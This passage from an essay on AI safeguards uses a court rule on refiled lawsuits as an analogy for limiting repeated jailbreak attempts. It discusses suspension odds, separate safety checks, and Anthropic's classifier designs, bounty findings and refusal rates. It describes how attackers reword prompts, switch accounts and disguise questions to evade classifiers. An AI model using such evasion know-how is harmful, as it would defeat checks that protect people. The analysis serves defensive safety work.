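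A milder measure is to charge for the second attempt. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may order a plaintiff who dropped a case and filed it again to pay the costs of the first case, and may pause the new case until the plaintiff has paid. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether these costs can include attorneys' fees, which are usually the largest expense.

Harry Sargeant avoided paying by moving from federal to state court. In 2018 he was suing Daniel Hall in federal court, accusing him of conspiring to get into a computer server and an email account. On May 30 a magistrate judge, who assists the district judge, recommended dismissing the claims against Hall. Sargeant dropped the case five days later, before the district judge had acted on it, and about three weeks later sued Hall over the same conduct in a Florida state court. Hall asked the federal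 court to make Sargeant pay. In *Harry Sargeant, III v. Daniel Hall* (2020), Judge Jordan held for the Eleventh Circuit that the rule applies only when the second case is also in federal court.

This is closer to resampling than anything the Alabama lawyers did, because Sargeant read an unfavorable draft ruling, then dropped the case and started again elsewhere. The law deliberately allowed this. Judge Jordan explains that Rule 41 gives plaintiffs a short period to drop a case freely, before the defendant has put much time or money into it. Once the defendant has filed an answer or asked for summary judgment, the plaintiff needs either the other side's agreement or the judge's permission, which can come with conditions such as paying costs.

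An AI company could leave the first few attempts at a request unrestricted and limit later ones, since people with legitimate requests get nearly all of the benefit from the first few. The company would have to count attempts by account.

Suspension can do more than a limit on attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failed attempt leads the company to suspend the account with probability d. Then

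chance of success before suspension = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

If p is 0.1 percent and d is 1 percent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9 percent, even with unlimited requests. Without suspension, the same attacker would eventually succeed.

An attacker who can open new accounts gets another 9 percent chance with each one, and ten accounts bring the total to about 61 percent. How well suspension works therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account. A chatbot user may need only a new email address, or can move to another company, much as Sargeant moved to a state court where the federal rule on costs did not apply. A lawyer would find it much harder to start over under a new identity. Burke ordered the three lawyers he sanctioned to give copies of the reprimand to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judges in their other cases, according to the ABA Journal.

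The company also has to recognize a repeated request. Software can easily match identical prompts, but *Escaping Alignment* proves that an attacker does at least as well by trying a new wording each time as by repeating one. A limit on identical prompts would therefore mostly catch honest users pressing "regenerate". Matching reworded prompts requires judging whether they are requests for the same thing. That judgment can be wrong, because a novelist revising a scene and an attacker varying a prompt both produce a long series of similar requests.

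Counting blocked requests is easier than matching them, but honest users have requests blocked too. In the most recent system described below, Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary queries. If all users were flagged at that rate, someone who sent 2,000 queries would have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag. A company that suspended accounts after a single flag would lose many of its most active customers. Requiring three flags within 100 queries would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 50,000 for any given 100 queries. But the rate varies between users, and a chemistry teacher whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones may get three flags in an afternoon.

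Another option is to tell each new instance that an earlier one refused. But the door-in-the-face experiments suggest this could make a model either more or less likely to comply, so the software around the model probably has to enforce the limit.

All of these measures require the company to store what people asked and link it to their identities. People ask chatbots about illnesses, crimes and employers, and the questions that are refused may be the ones they least want a company to keep. Sharing the records between companies would make it harder for attackers to switch from one company to another, but would also spread that information more widely.

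A mistaken refusal would also become harder to correct, since users usually have no way to appeal one. If a company wants refusals to bind the user, it should offer a review, perhaps by a person or a more capable model. Reviewing every refusal would be expensive, but review is more reasonable for the few subjects on which a wrong answer could do great harm.

### Requiring a second approval

The magistrate judge in Sargeant's case recommended dismissal, but only the district judge could order it, and Sargeant dropped the case while waiting for that second decision. A company can also require a second decision by having a separate program check the request, the answer or both, so that one permissive decision by the model is not enough.

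If a model complies with 1 percent of an attacker's harmful attempts and a safety check misses 1 percent of those, the attacker succeeds on 1 attempt in 10,000, provided the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. The check also has to be separate from the model's sampling. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety verdict the model generates with its answer is redrawn at every attempt, while the verdict of a separate, fixed check is not.

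An attacker can give a fixed check a new input by changing the wording, so Armstrong and colleagues tested their prompt check on randomly altered requests. It blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published, whether it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the attack themselves, the check blocked 99.9 percent of a sample of successful prompts with Claude and 99.8 percent with Llama. Llama thus recognized almost every prompt that had gotten a harmful answer from the same model.

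This is partly because random changes make a prompt look suspicious. Llama missed two of the 159 unaltered requests, a higher rate than for the altered ones. An attacker also faces conflicting demands, since the main model has to understand the prompt well enough to answer it while the check has to miss its meaning.

Armstrong and colleagues expect the check to make the attack about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of the power law. On that estimate, 10,000 attempts with the check would be about as effective as 20 without it. The fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts the success rate after 20 attempts at roughly 20 percent, compared with 78 percent after 10,000. An attacker could get back to 78 percent with five million attempts, which would cost more than $400,000 at the price Hughes and colleagues gave for GPT-4o.

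The estimate is based on misses being spread evenly over requests, which is probably wrong. In a set with ten random variations of each of the 159 requests, both versions of the check missed only one of the 1,590 prompts. That prompt was another variation of the request for racist invective, so the check missed one in ten for that request. Most of the other misses involved persuasive essays and pornography. The check may be far better than 99.8 percent on requests for weapons and far worse on a few others, where an attacker would need only a handful of extra attempts.

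The attackers in these tests were also not trying to fool the check. Their successful prompts had beaten models that lacked it, and someone who knew about the check would select for wordings that got past both the model and the check. Checking the answer as well would make that harder. When Armstrong and colleagues had Llama read the answers instead of the prompts, it blocked only 760 of 1,000, but it caught the answers to the three prompts that the prompt check had missed.

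On 250 ordinary prompts, the check wrongly blocked none with Claude and one with Llama, a question about how to meet women. With so few prompts, the true false refusal rate could be as high as 1.5 percent for Claude and 2.2 percent for Llama, which would be a lot for a service with millions of users. The check also requires the model to write out its reasoning five times per prompt with Claude, or 25 times with Llama, though about 12 seemed to be enough.

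### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more evidence about the downsides of such checks in a working product. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Their training starts from a list of permitted and restricted subjects, called a constitution, which is separate from Claude's constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. A language model uses the list to write harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

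In the first version, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. During one test, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which was enough to make one attack look like a complete success.

Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable.

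A later version was much more practical. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak during a bug bounty program.

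A success rate of just under 5 percent could still be too high if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. The real chance per attempt is probably lower for most questions and higher for a few. In the test with outsiders, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question at half detail, while only four contained answers to the hardest.

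Anthropic then tried to make the classifiers cheaper to run and harder to evade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers had beaten the earlier design partly with answers that looked harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. To save money, it then added a cheaper classifier in front, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe needs thousands of times less arithmetic than even a small separate model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost.

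The table compares the four designs. Cost is relative to the earlier design. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the usual detail.

| Design | Cost | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
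| Two stages | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in cost. The final design would add less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model, assuming the earlier one still added 23.7 percent. The refusal rate fell from 0.073 percent to 0.05 percent when Cunningham and colleagues compared the final design with their own rebuild of the earlier one. The improvement looks larger when they compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the original paper.

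The gain in security is also uncertain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. Even if the new design were no more secure, that many attempts would turn up one or none about 12 percent of the time. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing.

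These tests count a weakness as serious only if it works on most of the questions, so they don't measure the success of a best-of-N attack. Finding one such weakness in 198,000 attempts does not mean that only one attempt produced a harmful answer. An attacker's task is easier than the testers' if a single answer is enough, and harder if many are needed. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the harder case with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a long process. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers about all of them is about 0.6 percent. The 60 percent comes from the most successful tester, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions over all attempts, so it already allows for some persistence.

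Getting around a classifier can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising questions and answers, using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74 percent right, but only 49 percent with one method and 32 percent with the other. They still consider such attacks worrying, because the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

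A fixed check makes retrying less useful to attackers, but it also makes mistaken refusals harder to escape. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals in every million queries, and some of those queries are legitimate. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. A student whose question is wrongly refused can't get past the check by pressing "regenerate". Anthropic accepts this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where one wrong answer could contribute to many deaths. For a protest flyer or a question about a lease, a fixed check would prevent very little harm and would stop users from getting around a mistaken refusal by trying again, which is the only remedy most of them have.
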